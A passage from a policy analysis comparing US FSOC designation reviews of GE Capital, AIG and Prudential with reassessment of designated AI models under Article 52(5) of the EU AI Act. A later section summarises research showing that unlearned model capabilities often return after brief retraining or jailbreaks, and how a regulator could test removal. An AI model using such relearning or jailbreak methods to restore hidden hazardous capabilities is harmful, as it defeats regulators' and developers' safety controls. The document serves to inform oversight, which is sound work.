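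FSOC reviews each designation every year, but it promises a vote and reasons only to a company that contests its designation during the review. If the members keep the designation, they send that company a notice that gives their main reasons and responds to its most material points. Contesting the designation every year is therefore worthwhile, even with a weak case, because the company finds out what the members still object to.

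FSOC publishes its reasons for rescinding a designation. It generally doesn't publish its reasons for keeping one, though the company may disclose them.

A company can ask FSOC for a review before the next annual one if "an extraordinary change" materially affects FSOC's analysis. FSOC may grant or refuse the request.

### A split council

Rescinding a designation under section 113(d) requires the same two-thirds majority, including the chair, as making one. On a full council, that is seven of the ten votes.

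If at least seven of the council's ten members think a company meets the standard, they can designate it, and if at least seven think it doesn't, they can release it. If four, five or six think it meets the standard, the company keeps its current status, so the same split of views can leave one company designated and another undesignated.

The rule disadvantages a company that FSOC designated by a narrow margin. If one member of the majority in a 7–3 vote later changed their mind, the council would no longer have the votes to designate the company. But the company would be released only if four of those seven members changed their minds or left office. Release also requires the chair's vote, so the chair alone can keep a designation in place. A recusal has the effect of a vote against release, just as it had the effect of a vote against designation in Prudential's case.

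Requiring broad agreement before releasing a company from designation can be justified. Designation is supposed to protect the financial system in bad times, and a simple majority might end it after a few quiet years or a change of political mood. The requirement also weakens FSOC's duty to rescind. FSOC must rescind if it finds that the company no longer meets the standard, but it can make that finding only by a two-thirds vote.

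### The 2015 procedures and the 2026 proposal

In February 2015, FSOC issued supplemental procedures for dealing with companies during annual reevaluations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the procedures described companies' opportunities to meet council members and staff.

According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the 2015 procedures also allowed a company to contest its designation at an oral hearing before the council every five years. The summary doesn't describe any deeper analysis by FSOC's staff to accompany the hearing. FSOC repealed the 2015 procedures in December 2019, but the five-yearly hearing appears again in the 2023 guidance.

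FSOC's March 2026 proposal repeats the reevaluation procedure almost word for word, including the hearing. The important change is to the definition of a threat, which under the text in the Federal Register would again have to be capable of causing "severe damage" to the broader economy. Because reevaluations use the same standard as designations, the higher threshold would also make release easier. A company whose failure would substantially impair lending without severely damaging the economy would meet the current standard but not the proposed one.

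It is less clear whether FSOC could release such a company if nothing about it had changed. Both the 2023 guidance and the proposal focus on whether changes since the designation have caused the company to stop meeting the standard, and a new definition isn't obviously such a change. But section 113(d) takes priority over guidance and makes rescission depend only on whether the company still meets the standard, so FSOC could probably rescind the designation.

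Before any new designation, the proposal would also again require a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely the company is to fail. The part on reevaluations doesn't mention either. FSOC might therefore keep a designation it could no longer justify making, if the company could still pose a threat but the costs of supervising it outweighed the benefits. The company could argue that "the same standards of review" must include the cost test, but the proposal's wording weakens that argument because only the two grounds in the statute follow the phrase. FSOC could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the final version.

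FSOC voted unanimously to publish the proposal for 45 days of comment (U.S. Treasury, 2026). The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting shows that FSOC was still working on a final version then, and a news search for October 2026 found no final version. The change would affect nobody for now, because FSOC has no designated company to reevaluate.

### What a provider can request under Article 52(5)

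In the AI Act, the review starts with the provider. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52(5) sets four conditions for a request:

- The Commission has designated the model under Article 52(4), using the criteria in Annex XIII.
- At least six months have passed since the designation.
- The provider gives reasons for its request.
- Those reasons are "objective, detailed and new" and have arisen since the designation decision.

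The Commission "shall take the request into account" and "may decide to reassess" whether the model still presents systemic risks, again using Annex XIII. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before the next request.

"Objective" and "detailed" are fairly easy to apply. A provider should attach comparative test results if it says its model has fallen behind, or user figures if it relies on a loss of users. "New" is harder to apply. A competitor's release of a much better model after the designation clearly qualifies, and so does the departure of half the model's business users. An argument that the Commission misread the original evidence does not, because that reason existed from the start. The provider has to take that argument to the EU's General Court, normally within two months and ten days of learning of the decision.

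On the better reading of Article 52(5), a provider can use new evidence about an old fact to request reassessment. Suppose the Commission designates a model partly because a test suggests it can plan cyberattacks. Four months later, when it is too late to go to court, researchers find that the test was faulty and that the model never had the ability. The model hasn't changed, but the provider has a new reason to contest the designation, and Article 52(5) refers to new reasons, not new facts. A stricter reading would leave the provider with no procedure for correcting a mistake that nobody could have discovered in time.

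The text is generous in requiring only that the reasons have arisen since the designation decision, even if the Commission has reassessed the model in the meantime. A provider can therefore combine several small changes, as a company can at FSOC. Read literally, the text would also let a provider file a rejected argument again six months later, though the Commission would have good grounds for a short answer.

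### What Article 52(5) leaves out

The largest gap concerns models above the compute threshold. Even the Commission's rejection of a rebuttal doesn't count as a designation under Article 52(4), so the provider has no right to ask for a reassessment, however far the model falls behind newer ones.

The Commission can reassess a model below the threshold that it chose to designate, while an older and weaker model above the threshold keeps its status unless the Commission raises the threshold or agrees to consider a late rebuttal. This difference might be justified on the grounds that a model's cumulative compute never goes down, leaving nothing to reassess. But the presumption is about capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and a model's relative position changes whenever a competitor releases a better one.

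The express reference to paragraph 4 is a serious obstacle to accepting a provider's request by analogy, even if the provider argues that like cases should be treated alike and the Commission wants to agree. A reassessment under Annex XIII also wouldn't by itself remove a presumption that arises under Article 51.

Article 52(5) doesn't require the Commission to review any designation unless a provider asks, and it sets no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't cover refusals to reassess. The new six-month wait applies when the Commission keeps a designation "following its reassessment". If the Commission reads the request and declines to reassess, no wait applies, and the provider could in theory ask again the next day.

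General EU law fills part of this gap. Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions and to handle a company's affairs within a reasonable time, so the Commission can't ignore a request. If it does, the provider can formally call on it to act and go to court if it still hasn't responded after two months. The court could probably make the Commission answer, but it is much less likely to order a reassessment, because the word "may" leaves that choice to the Commission. The provider could still challenge a refusal that ignored strong new evidence.

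The Commission's guidelines can't close the main gaps, because a non-binding text can't give providers of presumed models a right that the Act gives only to providers of designated models. But the Commission could promise in guidelines to answer requests within a set time, such as three months, and would then need a good reason to break that promise. The Commission's page for providers explains where to send a request but gives no response time.

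The Act doesn't state what happens if the Commission decides in the provider's favour after a reassessment. The designation and its extra duties presumably end, but Article 52(5) mentions only a decision to maintain the designation. It is safest to assume that the duties continue until the Commission informs the provider of its decision, as they do when it accepts a rebuttal.

### Two calendars for 1 February 2027

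Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 FSOC designates an insurer and the Commission designates Birch, an AI model below the compute threshold. The insurer and Birch's provider each receive their decision that day.

| Date | The insurer | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | FSOC designates it | The Commission designates it and the extra duties begin |
| 3 March 2027 | Last day to challenge the designation in court | |
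| 12 April 2027 | | Last day to challenge the designation in court |
| 1 August 2027 | | First day on which the provider can request reassessment |
| 1 February 2028 | FSOC must have reevaluated the designation once | No review required |
| 1 February 2029 | FSOC must have reevaluated it twice | No review required |
| 1 February 2032 | FSOC must have offered an oral hearing | No review required |

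If the insurer sells its riskiest business in April 2027, it can ask for an early review at once. But if a competitor releases a far better model that month, Birch's provider has to wait until August to ask, however strong its case.

After that, the timing depends on how fast the Commission decides. If the provider files on 2 August 2027 and the Commission keeps the designation on 1 December, the provider can file again on 1 June 2028. A provider that always files as soon as it can will get a decision every six months plus however long the Commission takes. That matches FSOC's yearly reviews only if the Commission decides within six months. If it takes a year, the provider gets a decision every eighteen months.

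If the provider never files, Birch could keep its status indefinitely. Alder, the invented model above the threshold, could too if the Commission rejects its developer's rebuttal on 30 June 2027. The developer has no later date on which it is entitled to a review.

| | FSOC's annual reevaluation | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | FSOC, at least once a year; the company can ask for an earlier review after an extraordinary change | The provider, from six months after the designation |
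| What counts as new | Material changes at the company, in its markets or in its regulation; the total since designation decides | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation |
| Duty to decide | FSOC must reevaluate, and promises a vote if the company contests | The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess |
| Reasons | Written notice to a company that contests; published only for a rescission | None in Article 52; the Charter requires reasons for a refusal |
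| Majority for release | Two-thirds, including the chair | Simple majority of the Commission's members |
| If nothing happens | The designation continues, but FSOC has broken the law | The designation continues, lawfully if no request is pending |

### Whether yearly review is worth its cost

FSOC approved a budget of only $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if a thorough reevaluation took four people a year at $200,000 each, reevaluating one company would use nearly 9% of that budget, and reevaluating four would use about a third. The actual share may be lower because FSOC's member agencies lend their own staff, but analysts who reexamine old designations still have less time to look for new threats.

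Reviews also take up the company's time. In its March 2026 proposal, FSOC estimates that the paperwork under its designation rules takes 20 hours a year in total, assuming one company. That looks far too low for a company that seriously contests its status, since MetLife and FSOC exchanged material for more than a year before FSOC designated the company.

Reassessment on request takes less work than yearly reevaluation because providers choose which cases to bring. A company whose model still leads the field has little reason to apply, so the Commission doesn't spend time confirming that the designation should stand. This is the best argument for the design of Article 52(5), and it would be a good one if providers asked whenever they had a case.

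Providers may not request reassessment even when their models have fallen behind. The Commission may hold unpublished test results showing that competing models are more capable, but a provider can't base a request on results it hasn't seen. A provider may also prefer to keep carrying out the duties rather than tell the Commission, and perhaps its customers, that its model is no longer competitive. The public list of models with systemic risk would then become less and less accurate, even though every provider had acted sensibly.

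A schedule also makes it harder for an authority to avoid an awkward decision. Officials who end a designation can expect blame if something goes wrong later, whereas few people will notice if they leave it in place for another year. FSOC has to review each designation every year anyway, and it released GE Capital through a reevaluation in 2016. But a yearly duty doesn't guarantee a serious review. FSOC could meet it by adding a few pages to last year's analysis, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because FSOC rarely publishes the result.

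A short yearly check of an AI model could take much less work than a financial review. FSOC has to study each company's contracts, funding and trading partners separately, whereas the Commission can compare every designated model with the same set of scores. It needs up-to-date scores for the leading models anyway to judge new rebuttals. Hobbhahn and colleagues already propose updating the cut-off every six months. The provider could file current user numbers for the other criteria in Annex XIII. Only a model that had clearly fallen behind, or whose provider gave good reasons, would need a full reassessment.

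The extra duties should stay in force while the Commission checks a model, so that a backlog doesn't exempt a dangerous model from them. In return, providers should get a written answer by a fixed date. The Commission could introduce both the yearly check and the deadline for designated models under its existing powers, since nothing in Article 52 stops it from reviewing its decisions more often than providers ask. Giving the same right to providers of models above the compute threshold would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend Article 52(5).

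## How GE Capital left by changing its business

GE Capital was the first company that FSOC itself released from designation, and by then it had shed about half its assets. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) is the public version of the council's reasons and the fullest account of the case. The case shows the provider of a designated AI model how much change one regulator wanted and how it checked that the change was real.

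### From designation to rescission

FSOC designated GE Capital on 8 July 2013. At the end of 2012 the company had $549 billion in total assets, and its US customers included 57 million consumers, 201,000 small businesses and 243,000 commercial borrowers. About a fifth of its liabilities were short-term funding, which lenders and depositors could withdraw quickly.

In early 2015 GE Capital began meeting FSOC's staff to discuss its planned changes and how far they would reduce the risks. On 10 April its parent, General Electric, announced that it would sell most of GE Capital within 24 months. In the announcement, GE (2015) said that one of its aims was to end the designation.

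The Federal Reserve was still writing the stricter standards that GE Capital would have to meet as a designated company. Tarullo (2015) pointed out in *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo* that nobody could be sure GE would complete the sales, but it made no sense to ignore a plan that GE was already carrying out. The Federal Reserve (2015) therefore split its order of 20 July into two phases. Basic capital and liquidity requirements would apply from 1 January 2016 and the rest from 1 January 2018. The second phase would never take effect if FSOC released the company before then, which it did.

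FSOC opened its third annual reevaluation of GE Capital on 18 March 2016. The company filed its request for rescission on 31 March, met the council's staff in April and answered further questions in May and June. On 28 June the council voted to rescind the designation. The vote was unanimous, with one member recused, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

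FSOC decided only 89 days after the request, but its staff had been following GE's plan for more than a year. When it filed, GE (2016) said it had completed over 80% of its planned asset reductions. FSOC's main figures are for the end of 2015, adjusted for deals that had closed by April 2016, so it gave GE Capital credit only for completed sales.

### What changed in each transmission channel

In 2013 FSOC identified three transmission channels through which GE Capital's distress could spread. The figures below come from FSOC's explanation and from GE's (2016) public summary of GE Capital's request.

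| Measure | End of 2012 | At the request in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | | |
| Commercial paper outstanding | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Money market funds holding that paper | 51 | 0 |
| Exposures of global systemically important banks | $19 billion | $5 billion |
| **Asset liquidation** | | |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Loans and leases owed by customers (financing receivables) | $277 billion | $72 billion |
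| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion (10% of total assets) | $77 billion (29%) |
| **Critical function or service** | | |
| US consumer customers | 57 million | 0 |
| US small-business customers | 201,000 | 0 |
| **Overall size** | | |
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |

The biggest worry in the exposure channel was commercial paper, a kind of unsecured short-term debt. GE Capital had been the largest issuer in the US, with 3.3% of the market, and many of the buyers were money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts. If GE Capital had defaulted, some of these funds might no longer have been able to repay investors a full dollar per share. Investors might then have pulled their money out of other funds too, including ones that lent to banks. By the end of 2015, no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper, and its share of the market was below 0.1%.

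The parent company also took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt, so those lenders would lose money only if General Electric itself couldn't pay. Long-term debt fell from $269 billion at the end of 2012 to $159 billion in March 2016, which was still large.

The second channel, forced sales, matters most for a company that depends on short-term debt it may be unable to renew. In 2012 GE Capital had 58 cents of highly liquid assets for every dollar of short-term funding. By 2016 it had $5.50, mostly because it had cut that funding. Liquid assets also rose from 10% to 29% of total assets, more because the company shrank than because it held an extra $20 billion of them. The $77 billion it held in 2016 would have been only 14% of the old balance sheet.

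FSOC also considered that the company's remaining loans and leases were mostly in fields such as aviation, energy and healthcare, where other large financial firms had less at stake. Selling them at low prices would therefore do less direct damage to the big banks.

As for critical services, the company had stopped lending to US consumers and small businesses and had exited most of its lending to mid-sized companies. In total, it disposed of about $272 billion of assets. The largest groups were commercial lending and leasing ($99 billion), the retail finance business Synchrony Financial ($87 billion) and commercial property ($50 billion).

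### What FSOC left in place

GE Capital was still one of the world's leading aircraft lessors. FSOC also called it a complex company whose operations in many countries could make a quick and orderly bankruptcy difficult. Its remaining loans and leases would be hard to sell quickly, and a rapid sale could still lower prices.

Banks also remained indirectly exposed to GE Capital. In 2012 GE Capital had about $49 billion of credit lines with 54 financial institutions. It replaced them with a single line of about $42 billion from its parent, GE, which had its own lines with 44 institutions. In a crisis, GE could borrow from the banks to lend to GE Capital. The change therefore improved the reported figures more than it reduced the risk to banks that might have to lend the money.

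GE's summary shows that the face value of the company's derivatives hardly changed either, falling from $303 billion to $299 billion. In 2013 FSOC had regarded the risk from these contracts as relatively low, and GE Capital was now putting more of them through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and reduce the damage if one defaults.

The rescission left GE Capital with no US supervisor for the company as a whole. It had sold its American banks, so the Federal Reserve had authority over the group only because of the designation. Kansas still regulated its US insurance business, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority supervised its non-US operations, but only for as long as the company kept banking assets in the UK or elsewhere in the EU. Existing supervision is one of the factors in Section 113, so the loss of group-wide supervision counted against releasing GE Capital,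 but FSOC released it anyway.

These remaining risks didn't prevent rescission because FSOC's guidance at the time defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment severe enough to inflict significant damage on the broader economy. FSOC rescinded the designation because it concluded that the changes had "significantly reduced" the potential for harm through each channel.

One of the businesses GE Capital kept later caused heavy losses. This insurance business, which held about $36 billion of assets, no longer sold policies but still had to pay claims, including for long-term care. In January 2018 GE announced a $6.2 billion after-tax charge for the business, and GE Capital expected to add about $15 billion to its reserves over seven years. In 2020 GE agreed to pay a $200 million penalty to settle charges of disclosure failures in its power and insurance businesses between 2015 and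 2017, according to the enforcement record kept by NYU Law.

The losses show a limit to checking balance sheets. Regulators can confirm how much commercial paper a company has issued, but the cost of caring for policyholders decades from now is an estimate, which can be badly wrong even when every filing is in order. The losses don't show that FSOC was wrong to release the company, because insurance claims fall due slowly and GE could spread the payments over years. But the guarantee also depended on GE, which now had to fund the insurer. FSOC had acknowledged that the guarantee would help less if GE and GE Capital were in trouble at the same time.

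### How much of the change was due to designation

GE gave commercial reasons for the sales, and FSOC repeated four of them in its explanation. GE said that the market had become less favourable to large finance companies that borrow from investors instead of depositors, and that earlier deals, including the sale of Synchrony shares to the public, suggested other owners would value the assets more highly. It also said that it was a good time to sell financial assets and that it expected to benefit from concentrating on finance that supported its industrial businesses.

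GE wanted those industrial businesses to produce more than 90% of its earnings by 2018, up from 58% in 2014. It expected to return more than $90 billion to investors. The exit led to about $16 billion in after-tax charges, most of them non-cash. GE had begun to shrink GE Capital long before the designation. By GE's own measure, the money invested in the business fell from $538 billion in 2008 to $363 billion at the end of 2014.

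Weinberger (2015), in *GE To Provide Road Map For Firms To Escape SIFI-Dom*, gave designation a larger role, reporting on the day of the announcement that a desire to escape it had "largely driven" the sale. The two explanations overlap because stricter capital and liquidity standards may make it harder for a large finance company to earn an acceptable return. Designation probably made GE's exit faster and more complete. But GE had other good reasons to sell much of the business, so the case is weak evidence that designation alone can make a company restructure.

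### Whether other companies could copy it

The rescission showed that designation need not be permanent. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation a "two-way process", and the law firm Morgan Lewis expected the decision to encourage other designated companies to consider the same approach.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC* was more doubtful. It described GE Capital's path as "radical surgery" and asked whether something less drastic would have been enough, which is not clear from FSOC's explanation. Because the company had cut nearly everything at once, nobody learned whether FSOC would have released it at $350 billion in assets, or with $15 billion of commercial paper.

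General Electric was also unusual because it could give up most of its finance arm and still have a large business left. The Week's *The demise of GE Capital* makes this point by comparing GE with MetLife and JPMorgan, whose whole business is finance.

The sales may have moved some of the risk to other firms. Funds managed by Blackstone agreed to buy most of the property assets, Wells Fargo took some of the property loans, and Goldman Sachs took over the remaining US deposits. Money and Banking's *Not so fast*, written soon after the announcement, welcomed the sale but warned that shrinking one company doesn't help much if its activities continue elsewhere with weaker oversight. Deposits that move to a closely regulated bank are a smaller concern than loans that move to a lightly regulated fund. But FSOC only had to decide whether GE Capital still met the standard, not whether the whole system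 had become safer.

### What the provider of a designated model could change

The provider of a designated AI model could try to follow GE Capital's example if it hosts the model on servers it controls and customers use it over the internet. It could withdraw the model, restrict who uses it and with what tools, or retrain it to remove a capability. None of this works the same way once outsiders have their own copies.

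**Withdrawal** from the EU market is the most complete change. Most of the extra duties lose their practical purpose because customers there can no longer use the model. Article 52 doesn't mention withdrawal, so the provider should ask the Commission to confirm in writing that the status has ended. It should also stop using the model inside its other products. The duties may apply even to purely internal use, because the Act's preamble exempts some internal uses of general-purpose models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

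Withdrawing a single version isn't enough either. If a provider replaces "Birch 2" with "Birch 3" from the same pre-training run, the Commission still considers them the same model.

Providers are likely to withdraw models for commercial reasons, which were also behind GE's sales. They regularly retire old hosted models to free computing capacity for better ones. By then a provider will often have a newer model with systemic-risk status, so it will gain little from withdrawing the old one except having one fewer model to test and document.

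**Restricting access** can directly affect how a model measures against some of the criteria in Annex XIII. Suppose Birch, the invented model below the compute threshold, has 14,000 business users in the EU when the Commission designates it. If its provider cuts that number to 6,000, the model falls below the 10,000 at which the Annex presumes a high impact on the market. Stopping Birch from running software or browsing the web would also affect how it measures against another criterion, the tools a model can use.

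These steps would help most if the designation rested on reach, and much less if it rested on what Birch can do. Customers can also connect a model to their own tools. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for rebutting the compute presumption, and it may well treat a restriction the same way if the provider can lift it overnight, whereas GE couldn't have reversed its separation from Synchrony that quickly.

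**Removing a capability** comes closest to selling a risky division, since the provider keeps the rest of the model. A provider that removed Birch's ability to find security flaws would have a new and specific reason to make a request under Article 52(5), provided the capability was really gone. The provider would still have to address any other capability the Commission had relied on.

All of this applies only if the Commission designated the model. Reassessment isn't available for models above the compute threshold, so withdrawing the model is the only change that might help.

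The provider would also have to meet the extra duties while it made the changes. The AI Act has no counterpart to the Federal Reserve's two phases, which the Bipartisan Policy Center described as a kind of "suspended designation". However, the Commission could consider a credible withdrawal date when deciding what to enforce first. If a provider will retire a model in three months, it makes sense to insist on security and incident reporting but allow more time for a long new programme of evaluations.

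### How durable capability removal is

*Unlearning* is the removal of knowledge or skills from a trained model. A typical method is to train the model further so that it does badly on dangerous material but keeps its performance on everything else. Retraining from scratch without the dangerous material would be more reliable, but the developer would have to pay for the most expensive stage of development again.

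Most unlearning so far has hidden capabilities without removing them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method. Further training on as few as 10 examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored most of the model's hazardous capabilities. The experimenters concluded that existing unlearning methods were not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests.

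A removed capability may even return by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that harmless training for an unrelated task can undo unlearning. A provider that removed a capability and later trained the model to be better at customer service might restore the capability without knowing it.

The same work uses a test that helps tell whether knowledge is hidden or missing. The tester divides the dangerous material into two parts, T and V, and the developer makes the model unlearn both. The tester then retrains the model on T only and measures how well it does on V. As long as the facts in T don't reveal those in V, a big recovery on V means the model had kept the knowledge.

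Suppose Birch answers 74% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 28% afterwards, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. A simple before-and-after test suggests success. But if brief retraining on T raises its score on V to 70%, almost nothing was lost. If the score on V stays at about 30%, the claim of removal is much stronger. (These numbers are invented.)

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the failures to the features of the model that ordinary unlearning damages. Harmful and harmless skills share these general features, and an attacker can easily repair them by retraining the model. The proposed method avoids them. In a test on biological knowledge, it came close to ideal resistance to retraining and disturbed the model's general use of language 30 times less than the methods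 it was compared with.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) also reports that its method clearly beats earlier ones, partly because it blocks changes that would disrupt the model's other abilities. The survey describes a different approach, in which developers train the model so that small later changes to its parameters are less likely to restore the knowledge.

The most promising result for a regulator is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Distillation means training a second model to imitate the outputs of a first. The researchers used unlearning to remove a capability from the first model's outputs, then distilled that model into a second. The second model learned the visible behaviour but not the capability still hidden in the first. When the researchers tried to teach it that capability, it learned at about the same rate as a model trained from scratch on filtered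 data. They tested only language and arithmetic tasks, so the result is far from showing that the method works for the cyber skills of a leading model.

All three methods did well in tests by the people who proposed them, but an outside attacker may find a weakness those tests missed. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared twelve methods under three kinds of attack: retraining on the removed subject, retraining on other subjects, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions). Resistance to the three kinds of attack was related in complicated ways, so a regulator can't assume that a method that resists one will resist the others. The study didn't test adaptive attacks that develop over several messages, which might expose further failures.

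Ordinary customers can't exploit this fragility in a hosted model unless the provider lets them retrain it, but that protection comes from restricted access rather than the absence of the capability. Of the methods tested so far, distillation comes closest to real removal, and it amounts to building a replacement and withdrawing the original.

### What the Commission could verify

Most figures in FSOC's public explanation come from GE's own summary, partly because FSOC had to leave out confidential data. But FSOC had other sources to check them against. GE Capital filed detailed reports with the Federal Reserve, GE published annual accounts, and FSOC's staff consulted the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the UK regulator. Each sale also had a buyer with its own records. Given all these records, a false claim to have sold $50 billion of property loans would have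 been noticed.

| Change to a hosted model | What the Commission could check | How easily the provider could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the EU market | Whether customers can still reach the model; contracts; which models run in the provider's other products | Easily, but customers would notice |
| Fewer users | Account, billing and usage records, including those of companies that resell access | Easily |
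| Fewer tools | The provider's settings and the product itself, but not the tools that customers add | Very easily |
| Capability unlearned | Tests before and after, including retraining attacks with full access to the model | Often with a little retraining |
| Replacement by a distilled or retrained model | Training records, the same attacks, and proof that the old model is out of service | Only by relearning the capability or bringing the old model back |

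Withdrawal and user numbers are the closest match to what FSOC checked, because they leave records with customers, resellers and payment companies as well as with the provider. A model's capabilities leave no such records. To check that a capability had been removed, the Commission would need the model itself, the original version for comparison, and permission to retrain a copy. It should also keep some of its test questions secret so that the provider can't train the model on them. Even then, a good result would show only that the attacks it tried had failed to recover the capability.

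When a provider relies on unlearning, the Commission could therefore measure how much training restores the capability and compare that with how much a similar model that never had the capability needs to learn it. If the amounts are about the same, the provider has demonstrated removal as well as anyone currently can. If Birch needs 10 examples and the other model needs a million, the Commission should keep the designation.

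The Commission would also have to keep monitoring a model after ending its designation. FSOC could have seen from public accounts if GE Capital had started to rebuild its short-term borrowing. But an AI provider can restore a capability without any outward sign, and Article 52(5) doesn't require it to report the change. Unless the provider promises, before the designation ends, to report such changes, the Commission may learn of them only by asking.

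## How AIG and Prudential left, and the policy changes that followed

GE Capital had shed half its assets when FSOC released it from designation. AIG's assets were only 9% below their pre-designation level when it was released in September 2017, and Prudential's were 17% above theirs when it was released in October 2018. In releasing both insurers, FSOC relied heavily on a new view of how policyholders would behave in a crisis. MetLife, the fourth designated company, ended its designation through the courts.

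| Measure | AIG, end of 2012 | AIG, end of 2016 | Prudential, end of 2012 | Prudential, end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $498 billion | $709 billion | $832 billion |
| Total debt | $73 billion | $31 billion | $29 billion | $20 billion |
| Debt as a multiple of equity | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Assets as a multiple of equity | 5.0 | 5.4 | 11.6 | 9.7 |

The last row leaves out separate accounts, in which customers generally bear the investment risk themselves.

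### AIG's smaller balance sheet and the new analysis

FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for releasing AIG describes how the company had become less entangled with other financial firms. It had sold its aircraft-leasing business, which accounted for $24 billion of its debt in 2012, and its mortgage insurer. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the derivatives regulator, wrote in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members Regarding Rescission of Determination* on AIG that the company's net derivatives liabilities had halved to $2 billion. But AIG had done most of its shrinking before FSOC designated it. Its assets fell by about $500 billion between 2007 and 2012, and by only $50 billion in the next four years.

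In 2013 FSOC had also worried about forced sales. AIG's customers could cash in many of their life insurance policies and annuities (savings contracts that can pay a regular income) within seven days. If enough of them did so in a crisis, AIG would have to sell bonds quickly, which could lower the value of bonds held by others. FSOC judged this danger using the full cash value of every policy that customers could surrender immediately and a 30-day stress calculation.

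In 2017 FSOC looked more closely at how many customers would leave AIG. Some would lose insurance cover they couldn't replace if they left. Others would pay a surrender charge, and annuity holders under 59½ generally faced a 10% tax penalty. AIG could defer many payments for up to six months, and state regulators could suspend withdrawals. FSOC also added comparisons with AIG's own experience in the financial crisis and with several insurers that failed in 1991. It concluded that there was "not a significant risk" of forced sales disrupting markets.

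The evidence in FSOC's explanation is less reassuring than that conclusion. AIG had $52 billion of individual fixed annuities that customers could withdraw, 67% of it with no surrender charge, and $72 billion of group retirement annuities, 89% of it with no surrender charge. In total, customers could withdraw about $99 billion without a surrender charge, although annual limits applied to $6 billion of it. FSOC also accepted that suspending withdrawals might alarm other insurers' customers.

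### Six votes out of nine or ten

The council voted 6–3. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists the votes in favour as those of the Treasury Secretary, the Federal Reserve chair, the heads of three other agencies and the council's independent insurance expert. The heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency voted against.

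The three dissenters objected on different grounds. Martin Gruenberg of the deposit insurer argued that the key assumptions had changed since FSOC kept the designation in 2014 and 2015, but the risk of a run by policyholders had not. He thought the failures of much smaller insurers under moderate stress were a poor guide to the collapse of AIG in a severe crisis. Richard Cordray of the consumer bureau said GE Capital had shrunk deliberately, whereas AIG had shrunk because its business model "blew up".

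Melvin Watt of the housing agency accepted FSOC's conclusion about distress but pointed out that FSOC had never separately assessed AIG on the second ground in section 113, the threat from a company's activities. He argued that FSOC had to do so before finding that AIG no longer met the legal standard.

Watt also disputed the count. Jay Clayton, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recused himself, and six votes are two-thirds of nine members but only 60% of ten. Section 113 requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving". The more natural reading is that a recused member is still serving, in which case ending AIG's designation required seven votes and the company should have stayed designated. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, as chair, ruled that six were enough, and a simple majority upheld him. J. Mark McWatters, the credit union regulator, defended the ruling,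 arguing that a disqualified member isn't "then serving" for that matter.

Mnuchin's reading would also make designation easier. Under it, six votes instead of seven would have been enough in 2013, when one member recused herself from Prudential's case. FSOC avoided the problem in 2018 because another commissioner voted in Clayton's place.

### Prudential leaves with more assets than before

The rescission of Prudential's designation depended even more on the new analysis. According to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) for the decision, the company's overall exposures in capital markets did not appear to have changed significantly. Its long-term debt had fallen by 31% and its equity had risen by 38%, but its derivatives liabilities, securities lending and short-term secured borrowing had grown. Its legal structure was still complex, and any distress at the company was likely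 to coincide with a weak stock market.

FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) also record that the largest banks had less exposure to Prudential than before, and that New Jersey's insurance regulator now supervised the whole group. FSOC estimated that a shock to Prudential would do less damage through forced asset sales than in 2012, because the company had less leverage and more assets it could sell easily.

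The main revision again concerned withdrawals. In 2013 FSOC described past insurer failures but did not use them for estimates, because it had so little data on comparable companies. In 2018 it still had little data, but it applied the historical withdrawal rates to Prudential to get a range of outcomes. It admitted that one example, AIG in 2008, probably understated the danger because the government rescue had reassured customers. Even with the rescue, surrender rates in AIG's US retirement business had roughly doubled from a year earlier.

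FSOC's minutes show that staff recommended keeping Prudential's designation in 2014, and the resolution that kept it in 2015 records the same recommendation. In 2018 staff recommended rescinding the designation, and the council agreed unanimously. In *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Watt (2018) repeated his objection that FSOC had ignored the second ground for designation. He voted for release anyway because he thought Prudential would not meet that ground either.

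Both reviews overran the yearly schedule in section 113(d). AIG's took 18 months and Prudential's almost 29, partly because the companies asked for more time. Prudential had asked FSOC to wait for the appeals court's ruling on MetLife.

### Did the facts change, or the members?

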